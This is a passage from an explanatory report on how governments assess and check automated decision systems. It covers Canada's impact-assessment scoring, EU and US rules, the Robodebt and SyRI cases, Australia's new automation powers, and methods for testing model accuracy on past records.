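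| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision (2023 rules) | Who approves the launch (2023 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0 to 25% | None | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26 to 50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III, high | 51 to 75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior civil servant |
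| IV, very high | 76 to 100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the directive. The Government of Canada amended it on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The approval rules may therefore be stricter now.

The department chooses its own reviewers. They normally need five years of relevant experience, and they can come from a university, an advocacy group, a private firm or another part of government. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends people from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other. It lets departments pay reviewers but lists payment as a possible conflict of interest.

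The reviewers first check whether the department answered the questionnaire correctly, then examine areas such as data, fairness, privacy and security. They should have access to the model where possible, but they don't have to reproduce its results. If they call a problem major, the department will often have to make substantial changes before launch. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and the government encourages but does not require it to publish its reply.

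### Scoring an invented system

Suppose a federal department plans to buy a model that scores applications for a disability benefit and picks out the ones that need a full investigation. Its answers to the risk questions might add up like this:

| Area | Questions | Maximum | This system | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 | The applicants have disabilities, and some people may try to game the model |
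| System | 9 | 17 | 9 | An outside vendor built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 | Nobody can fully explain an individual score |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 | The score affects who gets a benefit |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 | An investigation can delay payment for months |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 | The model uses medical and income records |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 | |

The department divides 92 by 169 and gets 54 per cent, which is Level III, so it needs at least one expert reviewer. Under the 2023 rules, a person would have to make the final decision on each application, and the head of the department would have to approve the launch.

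The department then adds up its points for precautions, such as keeping an audit trail and giving applicants a way to appeal. If it has at least 80 per cent of the 77 points, it may take 15 per cent off its risk score. With 62 points, it qualifies and its risk score falls to 78.2, or 46 per cent, which moves the system down to Level II. With one point fewer, the system stays at Level III, where the 2023 rules require a person to make the final decision, as they do not at Level II. The department could reach 62 points without consulting anyone, because the questions about consultation carry only 10 of the 77 points.

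Missing information can have the same effect. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. If the vendor won't explain where some of its data came from, and this takes 8 points off the data area, the total drops to 84. That is just under 50 per cent, so the system reaches Level II without any precautions. The rule gives a department no credit for precautions it can't confirm, but it also lowers the risk score when the department can't answer a risk question. Nobody designed the form for a plan like Fresco's, but if someone filled it in for the Venus Project, most of the answers would be unknown, and a plan to reorganise the whole economy could look fairly harmless.

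The weights are also open to argument. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and nothing in the other areas, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and would be at Level II. Real systems always score something in the other areas, so this exact case won't arise. But someone chose weights that let data add more points than all harms to health, income and rights combined.

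Expert reviewers should catch a wrong level, since checking it is their first task. But a project that the department places at Level I gets no reviewer, so the most serious kind of underscoring is also the least likely to be found. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include software that looks for employment insurance claims in which a recalculation would change nothing. Using an older version of the questionnaire, the department gave it a raw score of 30 and put it at Level I, which meant no expert review and no notice to claimants. Level I may well be right, and the harm is limited because officers do the recalculation anyway if a claimant asks about her file. But if the software is wrong about a claimant who doesn't know she is due anything, she is unlikely to ask.

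### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Software that judges who qualifies for welfare benefits is on the Act's high-risk list. Before selling it, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For welfare software and most other uses on the list, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration. Outside testing bodies take part mainly in assessing some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products like medical devices that already needed outside certification.

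A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider must still register the system, but the 2026 amendments reduce the information it has to enter, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act*.

Article 27 requires a public body to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment describes where in its work the body will use the system, how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to a national regulator and enters a summary in an EU database. It doesn't have to wait for the regulator's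 approval, but the regulator can investigate later and order changes or withdrawal. In similar cases the body may rely on an assessment the provider has already written. This saves work, but it lets the provider supply both the system and the assessment of its risks.

None of this binds a welfare agency yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Until the rules take effect, an agency can adopt a welfare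 model without an Article 27 assessment, though data protection law may require a different one.

The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules for US federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects how it will perform in real use. If the vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can run cases through the system and examine the output. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering expected benefits, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk.

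An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work, and must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. Small pilots can also be exempt. A waiver is sometimes justified. For example, if a flood-warning model is ready a week before a storm and full testing would take a month, people may be safer with the partly tested model. But the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which gives the officer some reason to favor granting waivers.

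### What registers and vendors leave out

Canada's rules have been in place the longest of these, so there is some evidence of what departments do with them. In November 2025 the government published its first federal AI register. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems on it, from 42 federal bodies. They counted what the entries contained, then coded the descriptions by theme, noting how each entry treated data, uncertainty, staff training and human judgment, and what it left out.

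About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees rather than the public. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Many listed speed or a lower workload as an expected benefit, but few described how staff would learn to recognise a wrong output. The border agency's entry for Fuzzy Search, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, lists 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register, but contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used in processing visa applications, does not appear under that name.

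Few of the entries came with a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count, by a research centre at Western University, of 303 automated tools in Canada, of which only 4 per cent had a government assessment that the public could read. The directive applies only where a system makes or supports a decision about someone, and many tools of this kind search documents or translate text, so the 4 per cent figure is not a compliance rate. To calculate that rate, someone would first have to work out which of the tools fall under the directive, and the register can fairly be criticised for not making this easy.

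The study's four researchers examined only descriptions of the systems, so a poor entry may belong to a department that tests its software carefully. One of them did the first round of coding, and all four then settled disagreements by discussion, without measuring how often separate coders would have agreed. The counts are therefore more reliable than the interpretation of what the entries leave out.

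Departments often depend on vendors for information, and the second study looked at what vendors provide. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors to fill in an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale of disclosure, then resolved their disagreements.

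The vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Reporting on performance was hardly better. No results appeared in 21 FactSheets, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some other vendors gave numbers, such as 90 per cent accuracy in internal testing, but did not describe the test cases. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, which an outsider could have tried to reproduce.

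Vendors had some respectable reasons for leaving answers blank. Some feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Others had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. Vendors also had a commercial motive, because they treated the FactSheets, which the coalition publishes in a searchable list, partly as advertising. The sample covers only vendors that chose to take part in the coalition, so others may disclose more or less. When an answer is blank, the buyer can't yet tell whether the product is bad.

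An agency that writes a right to test into the contract can check the vendor's 90 per cent figure itself. This is better than promising to keep the vendor's answers secret, which could get fuller answers but would prevent researchers and applicants from checking them. Canada's 2023 text includes a right to test for software under a proprietary licence. The government can access and test the system for an audit or investigation, and can authorise outside parties to do so.

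### When the first checker wants the system

Under the Canadian, European and American rules, a body that wants the system to go ahead makes the first assessment. Such a body might underrate the risks, but neither 2026 study shows that this happens. The studies show missing information, which could come from bias, haste or a badly designed form. To test for bias, a government could take a random sample of 50 assessed systems and have outsiders answer the same questionnaire from the same documents, without seeing the department's answers. Suppose the department and the outsiders disagree about the risk level in 16 cases. If the departments were merely careless, their level should be lower than the outsiders' in about half of them. If it is lower in 13, bias is a much better explanation, since carelessness would produce a split that lopsided only about one time in fifty.

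There is still a good case for letting the department check first. Its staff know which letters go out automatically and what happens to someone whose payment stops, which an outsider would need weeks to learn. They can also start early, while the design is still easy to change. Outside reviewers are also scarce. If an expert review takes two months, one reviewer would need 68 years to cover all 409 systems on Canada's register. Most of those systems help employees with internal work, so reviewers should focus on the few that make important decisions about people.

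A published self-assessment can also help people who want to challenge it. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer for a report that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. He reads the published assessments to find out how the immigration agency's software affects decisions about his clients. A department's published description of its system gives him something specific to dispute. Kuehnert and colleagues similarly defend the FactSheets because they think a vague answer gives a buyer a reason to ask a better question, though they advise the coalition not to certify products on the FactSheets alone.

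This defence only works if the department publishes the assessment and somebody reads it. Two inexpensive changes could make the assessments more reliable. A government could have outsiders rescore a random sample every year, including systems at Level I, so that no department could count on avoiding review by scoring low. It could also reverse the rule about unknown answers to the risk questions, so that a department that doesn't know where the data came from has to choose the highest-scoring option. The department with the disability model would then have a strong reason to ask the vendor.

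## Whether the law allows the decision to be automated

A department can answer an impact assessment honestly, get a low score, and still lack the legal power to do what it plans, because officials have only the powers the law gives them. A welfare statute typically sets out who decides a claim, which facts count and how a claimant can appeal, and software has to follow those rules. Before adoption, someone should find out whether a statute permits the agency to automate the decision, whether the person affected can learn the reasons, and whether she can appeal to someone who can change the result. An appeal is little use without reasons, because a claimant who receives a demand for $4,000 with no calculation doesn't know which figure to dispute.

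Many statutes require an official to be "satisfied" of something, and it isn't obvious that a program can be. Australia's Federal Court faced a version of this problem in Pintarich (2018). The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt. He paid the sum in the letter, but the tax office later asked for the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that there was no decision for him to rely on, because no official had thought about the matter and reached a conclusion. A parliament can avoid this problem by legislating to treat a program's output as the official's own decision.

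Before adoption, the agency's lawyers advise on whether existing law is enough, and if it isn't, parliament has to vote on a new law. More independent reviewers usually become involved only after adoption. An ombudsman investigates complaints and makes recommendations, which an agency can ignore. A tribunal can replace a wrong decision with the right one, but only for the person who appealed. A court can declare a whole practice unlawful if someone is willing to sue and can afford to.

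### How Robodebt made false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023.

The tax office's records generally gave a person's earnings for a whole year or a long part of it, but Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight. The department's software estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the total evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

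Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100. A café employs a casual waitress all year. She earns $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 13 she gets no shifts and claims the full benefit. She reports all of this correctly. Her tax record shows $20,800, which the software divides by 26 to get $800 a fortnight.

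| For each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $350 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $4,550 |

A second waitress who really earned $800 every fortnight, but hid it and claimed the full benefit for 13 fortnights, would owe exactly $4,550. Both women have the same tax record, so nobody can tell from the yearly total which one owes the money.

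The department wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct their income. If someone couldn't find payslips from five years earlier, or never saw the letter, the department could use the averaged figure. This moved the burden of proof onto the claimant, who often had worse records than the government. Self-Employed Australia quotes the Commission as calling the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place". Officials also seem to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report income, which could justify adding a penalty.

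The scheme recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. In 2020, the government agreed to repay the money. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

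### Where someone could have stopped it

The legal fault was in the plan, so checkers could find it without the finished software. At least six had a chance to act on it.

| When | Who | What happened | What would have stopped the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Department of Human Services | Its outline of the scheme did not identify legislation as a barrier | Asking its lawyers whether an average can prove a debt |
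| November 2014 | Lawyers advising the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy | They advised that averaging did not accord with legislation | Passing the advice on, and refusing to support the plan |
| 2015 | Ministers | They approved a budget measure on the basis that it needed no new law | Asking to see the legal advice |
| 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | The office recommended clearer letters and more help, but did not rule on legality | Reporting publicly that the legal question was open |
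| From 2017 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Members struck down individual debts that relied on averaging | Applying those rulings to everyone with such a debt |
| 2019 | Federal Court | Two women sued, and the government conceded the second case | This did stop it |

The problem would have been easiest to fix at the time of the 2014 advice, because no claimant had yet received a letter. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, explains that Social Services sought the advice independently after hearing about the plan in October. According to SBS, the department did not pass the advice on. Ministers treated the measure as needing no new law, so Parliament never had a bill on averaging to debate. A bill would have given its committees an occasion to ask about the legal basis.

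The scheme began as a pilot, but a pilot of debt collection mainly measures how much money comes in. People often pay an unlawful debt as readily as a lawful one, so the amount collected doesn't reliably show whether the debts are lawful.

By the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. The Commission found that the departments had misled the investigators. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface, in which Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. She also made damning comments about the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's office, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's selection of extracts.

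The tribunal had the right answer, but a ruling at its first level settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish it. If the department had appealed, a higher level would have given a published ruling, but the department did not appeal the cases it lost and carried on as before. An agency can profit from doing this. If one debtor in a hundred appeals and every one of them wins, an agency that ignores the tribunal's reasoning still keeps 99 per cent of the money.

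In November 2019, five years after the lawyers' advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Days later, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared by consent that her debt had no valid basis.

Two of the Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automation. In one, the Commission asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation on each department's website, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. In the other, it asks the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

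A new framework would not by itself have prevented the failure of 2014, when existing law was clear enough for lawyers to spot the problem but their advice went no further. A government could address this by publishing, before launch, the statutory provision it relies on and its lawyers' conclusion. Governments usually keep legal advice confidential so that lawyers will be frank, but that is a better reason to withhold the full text than to withhold the conclusion.

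### SyRI and the secret model

A Dutch court stopped the government's fraud-detection system even though the system had a statute behind it. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined personal data from different public bodies to flag people for investigation over benefits, allowances and taxes. Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, sued. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence.

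Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, it must meet a pressing social need, be proportionate to that need, and do no more damage than the available alternatives.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need, which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* found somewhat disappointing. But they also held that a government using new technology with potentially serious effects on privacy has a special responsibility to strike a fair balance, and that the SyRI legislation did not strike one. They considered transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose that justified collecting it) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). Bouter (2020), who thought the victory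 was a sham in practice, quotes their conclusion that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

The state lost partly because it would not disclose SyRI's risk model or the indicators it used. It argued that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour, which is a reasonable worry. If investigators treat very low water use as a sign that someone really lives elsewhere, a cheat who knows this can leave a tap running. But the secrecy also meant that the judges could not check the state's description of the system, and people whose records it used had no good way to find out what it had done with them. The court did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or that it discriminated, but the state had not supplied the information anyone would need to rule those things out.

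ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) records that the court ordered the government to stop using the fraud model SyRI. The ruling leaves room for other fraud models, including ones whose details are hidden from the public, if they have better safeguards. A government could, for example, show the full model to a judge or independent auditor in confidence.

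A lawyer could have found Robodebt's fault by comparing the plan with the benefit rules. SyRI was harder to judge in advance, since reasonable lawyers can disagree about whether it struck a fair balance. Its developers could still have asked themselves whether they would be willing to explain the model in court.

### Australia after the Royal Commission

Three years after the Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions. On 20 July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies. According to a Russian news report, *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), the government had not yet decided which systems the rules would cover, whether they would bind contractors, what explanations people would get, how appeals would work or who would oversee the framework.

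The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation on the subject in January 2025. By early November 2026 it had still not given a date for a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report by Tin Tức TTXVN. The report covers *Computer Says No*, in which the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. The centre wants compulsory audits, a public list of systems and an independent supervisor.

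Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a general ban on automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions, along with risk assessments, meaningful explanations, a public register and audits by the Ombudsman. OPAX's summary is machine-written, so these details may be inaccurate. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November.

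People often can't find out whether a computer decided their case. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's office reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four disclosed that they automate decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. Some of the other 19 may have nothing to disclose because they don't use their authority, but reviewers found outside evidence of automation at two of them.

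#### The aged-care tool

Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter what they learn about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which then classifies the person for home-care funding. The assessors could not override the result. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had declined received less support than before. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. Many people wanted their results reconsidered, but it is hard to tell how often the tool is wrong without knowing how many assessments were done and how many reviews succeeded.

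The Ombudsman's office confirmed in April 2026 that it was investigating complaints. The Senate then passed a bill that would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, but the House had not passed it by late July. In November, Tin Tức TTXVN still described assessors as unable to correct a wrong result, so the change does not appear to have taken effect.

An advantage of a fixed classification is that the same answers always lead to the same class, whereas two assessors may judge the same frail man differently. However, the tool cannot account for anything the form doesn't ask about. An appeal can correct for such an omission, but only if the reviewer is allowed to depart from the tool's result.

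### Computers that make "evaluative determinations"

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, now has the broadest of the new powers. Parliament passed the changes on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed them the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). The changes let a computer program make "evaluative determinations", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. They treat the program's action as that of the agency's chief executive, which deals with the difficulty in Pintarich.

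The government's case rests heavily on the volume of claims. The agency handles more than 660,000 a day and cannot process them all by hand, according to the responsible minister's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (Parliament of Australia, 2026). If each claim took a person one minute, the agency would need nearly 1,500 people processing claims for seven and a half hours a day. It already uses software for much of this work, and the government wanted to give that software clear legal authority, which is sensible after Robodebt.

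The power also has limits:

1. The program may act only under provisions on a list. Parliament put four sections on it, mainly about claims, payments and prices. The minister can add more, and Parliament can disallow the addition.
2. The chief executive has to authorise the program in writing and cannot delegate this.
3. For an evaluative determination, the chief executive writes a standard operating procedure. It names circumstances that a program can establish objectively, and the outcome that must always follow from them.
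4. The agency publishes the proposed procedure seven days before the chief executive makes it. The House added this step in July.
5. The program decides the cases that fit, and a person decides the rest.

For example, the procedure might approve cheap equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the participant's plan. Few people would object to that. Officials have already turned the judgement into a rule before the program runs, so "forming a state of mind" makes what the software does sound more alarming than it is.

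Legislators often grant discretion because they can't foresee every case, but the new law permits automatic refusals as well as approvals. A program that refuses a second wheelchair cushion within a year, for example, would refuse a woman whose first cushion was ruined in a flood. She needs a person to consider the flood, so she needs to know she can ask for this.

iTnews reports that Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that automated decisions would be harder to review. The government says review rights stay the same. As the law is written, this is largely right. An automated decision has the same appeal rights as if an official had made it, the chief executive can replace a wrong result, and courts keep their role. But the law does not create an appeal on the merits where none existed before.

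Santow's worry is more justified when the agency breaks the new safeguards. The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program does only what an official could validly do, and any notice that the law already requires must disclose that a computer acted. Failing to do either does not by itself invalidate the decision. The government does not want a missing sentence in a letter to put thousands of daily payments in doubt. That is a good reason to protect payments people have already received, but a poor reason to uphold refusals, because they harm the person who never got the notice.

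The larger dispute is about plans, which set how much support each participant gets. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported on an internal briefing suggesting that computers would generate plans and staff could not amend them. The agency publicly promised that month that trained staff would always approve plans, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. Both could be true, since staff could approve plans without having the power to change them. The government left the new planning provisions off the list for automation because it considered the work on them unfinished, but the minister could add them later.

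Ability News' *The end of the NDIS* reports that Senator David Pocock still called the automation provisions unacceptable in August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the last Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no change to those provisions. It does list new protections against wrongful debts, which require the agency to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and explain any decision to recover the money.

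If rules like these had applied to Robodebt, the department would probably have had to publish its averaging rule a week before using it, and a welfare lawyer could have found the fault in an afternoon. But the department would not have had to respond to her, and nobody outside it would have had to approve the rule.

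## Testing accuracy on past records

Even when the law allows an office to automate a decision, the proposer must show that the system gets the decision right. The cheapest way to test this is retrospectively, by having the system score past cases whose outcomes the office already knows. A retrospective test harms nobody because officials have already decided those cases, but a badly designed one can easily make a poor model look good.

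At a welfare office, the test would go roughly like this:

1. The office fixes the outcome, for example that an investigator found an overpayment of more than $500. It should already have asked whether that record measures what it cares about.
2. It splits its past applications in two, gives one part to the developers and holds back the other.
3. The developers build a model and hand it over.
4. Someone who didn't build the model uses it to score the held-back applications, and compares the scores with what investigators found.
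5. The same person applies the baseline to the same applications. The baseline might be the caseworkers' own choices, or a rule that uses two or three answers on the form.

The office holds cases back because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new applications. The held-back cases should be the more recent ones, since the model will have to score future applicants. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) did this with German unemployment records in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. They trained a model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011, used 2012 to tune it, and tested it on 2015. They skipped 2013 and 2014 because they followed each person for up to 24 months, so an office starting to use the model in January 2015 would not yet have had full results for anyone who lost a job after 2012.

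### Counting the errors

Each application in the test ends up in one of four groups. A true positive is a flagged application that really contains an error, and a false positive is a flagged application that doesn't. A false negative contains an error that the model missed, and a true negative is a correct application that the model left alone. Three measures come from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of wrong applications that the model flags.
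- Specificity is the share of correct applications that it leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flagged applications that are really wrong.

In an invented example, an office receives 10,000 applications, 3 per cent of which are wrong, and its model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |
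| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The model flags 1,240 people, and 970 of them are innocent. Its precision is 270 out of 1,240, or about 22 per cent. Yet its vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90 per cent accurate, because it is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 applications. (A program that never flagged anyone would be 97 per cent accurate.)

The precision is low because of the base rate, the share of applications that really are wrong. Ten per cent of 9,700 correct applications is far more than 90 per cent of 300 wrong ones. In general:

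precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 20 per cent of the applications were wrong, the same model would flag 1,800 wrong applications and 800 correct ones, and its precision would be 69 per cent. A vendor's precision figure from a city with many errors is therefore a poor guide to the model's precision in a city with few. If only 3 per cent of applications were wrong and the sensitivity were the same, the model would need a specificity above 97 per cent for most of the applications it flagged to be wrong.

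A precision of 22 per cent can still be useful, because checking 1,240 applications at random would find about 37 errors instead of 270. The 970 needless checks may be acceptable if a clerk only rereads a form, but if the office stops payments during an investigation, 970 households lose their income needlessly. The number of needless checks depends on the score at which the office starts flagging people, so two models are only comparable if they flag the same number of people or if the office tests them at several cut-offs.

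The number of wrong applications in the test also matters. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about 30. If the model caught 27 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90 per cent, but the true figure could easily be from about 75 to 97 per cent.

### Leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examines leakage, a common reason models do better in tests than in use. Leakage is a link between the inputs and the answer that exists only because of how the data was collected or prepared. One study that predicted high blood pressure, for instance, included the use of blood pressure drugs among the inputs. A model can do very well with that information, but a doctor who knows a patient takes the drugs doesn't need the prediction.

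Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The examples here transfer them to the welfare office.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| No separate test cases | The developers test the model on the applications they built it from |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing incomes with an average that includes the held-back cases |
| Joint choice of inputs | They look through all the cases for questions that go with errors, and only then split them |
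| Duplicates | The same application is in both parts |
| Illegitimate inputs | The data include "has a repayment plan", which the office sets up only after finding an error |
| Data from the future | They train on applications from 2025 and test on applications from 2023 |
| Related cases | A household's March application is in one part and its April application in the other |
| Unrepresentative test cases | They leave out disputed cases, which are the hardest to judge |

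To see how much leakage matters, Kapoor and Narayanan checked research on predicting civil wars. Of 124 papers, they found 12 that tested a predictive model on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the scores for Epic's sepsis tool.

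Reviews collected from 17 fields found leakage in 294 papers. The collection included only reviews that reported errors, so this number can't show how common leakage is. It is probably an undercount for those fields, though, since most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code.

A welfare office is often in a worse position than those reviewers, because a vendor may not share its code or data. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form in which developers argue that their results are free of leakage, but they admit that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. An office can protect itself better by testing the finished model on applications that arrived after the vendor delivered it. The office should score each application from a copy of the file as it stood on the day of the application, before anyone added notes about later events.

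### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Testing also requires knowing how each case turned out, but records often show this only for people whom officials treated in a certain way. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Liu and colleagues explain it with bail. A defendant who can't pay may stay in jail until trial, in which case the court never finds out whether he would have turned up if released. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes the same gap in child maltreatment hotlines. The welfare office has it too, because it knows about errors only in the applications it investigated.

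Court records don't show whether jailed defendants would have turned up if released, which can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants and 100 of those miss court. If all 1,000 had been released, the number missing court could have been anywhere from 100 to 300, depending on how many of the 200 jailed defendants would have turned up. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for comparing algorithms with human decisions when the judge sees something that the records omit. Getting a single figure requires an extra assumption, for example that two defendants who look the same on paper are equally risky even if the judge jailed only one of them. Developers can also fill in the missing outcomes, but every method relies on assumptions that nobody can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy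 in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

Kleinberg and colleagues used records from New York City to get around part of the problem. Their model predicted failure to appear in court, which the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* describes as the only legal basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases. They relied on the fact that defendants are assigned to judges almost at random and that some judges release more people than others.

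In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 miss court. The researchers have the model pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, as if it were jailing them. If 50 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 include 85 who did. The model has then done better than the strict judge, with 85 missed court dates instead of 100 for the same number of people jailed. The outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released all 900.

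A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that a model could reduce crime, which they measured mainly by failure to appear, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. The comparison between judges supports a narrower claim. It works only if the judges see similar defendants. It also tests a model used after a lenient judge has already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of something she noticed in the courtroom. And it can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method heuristic and sums up the result as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

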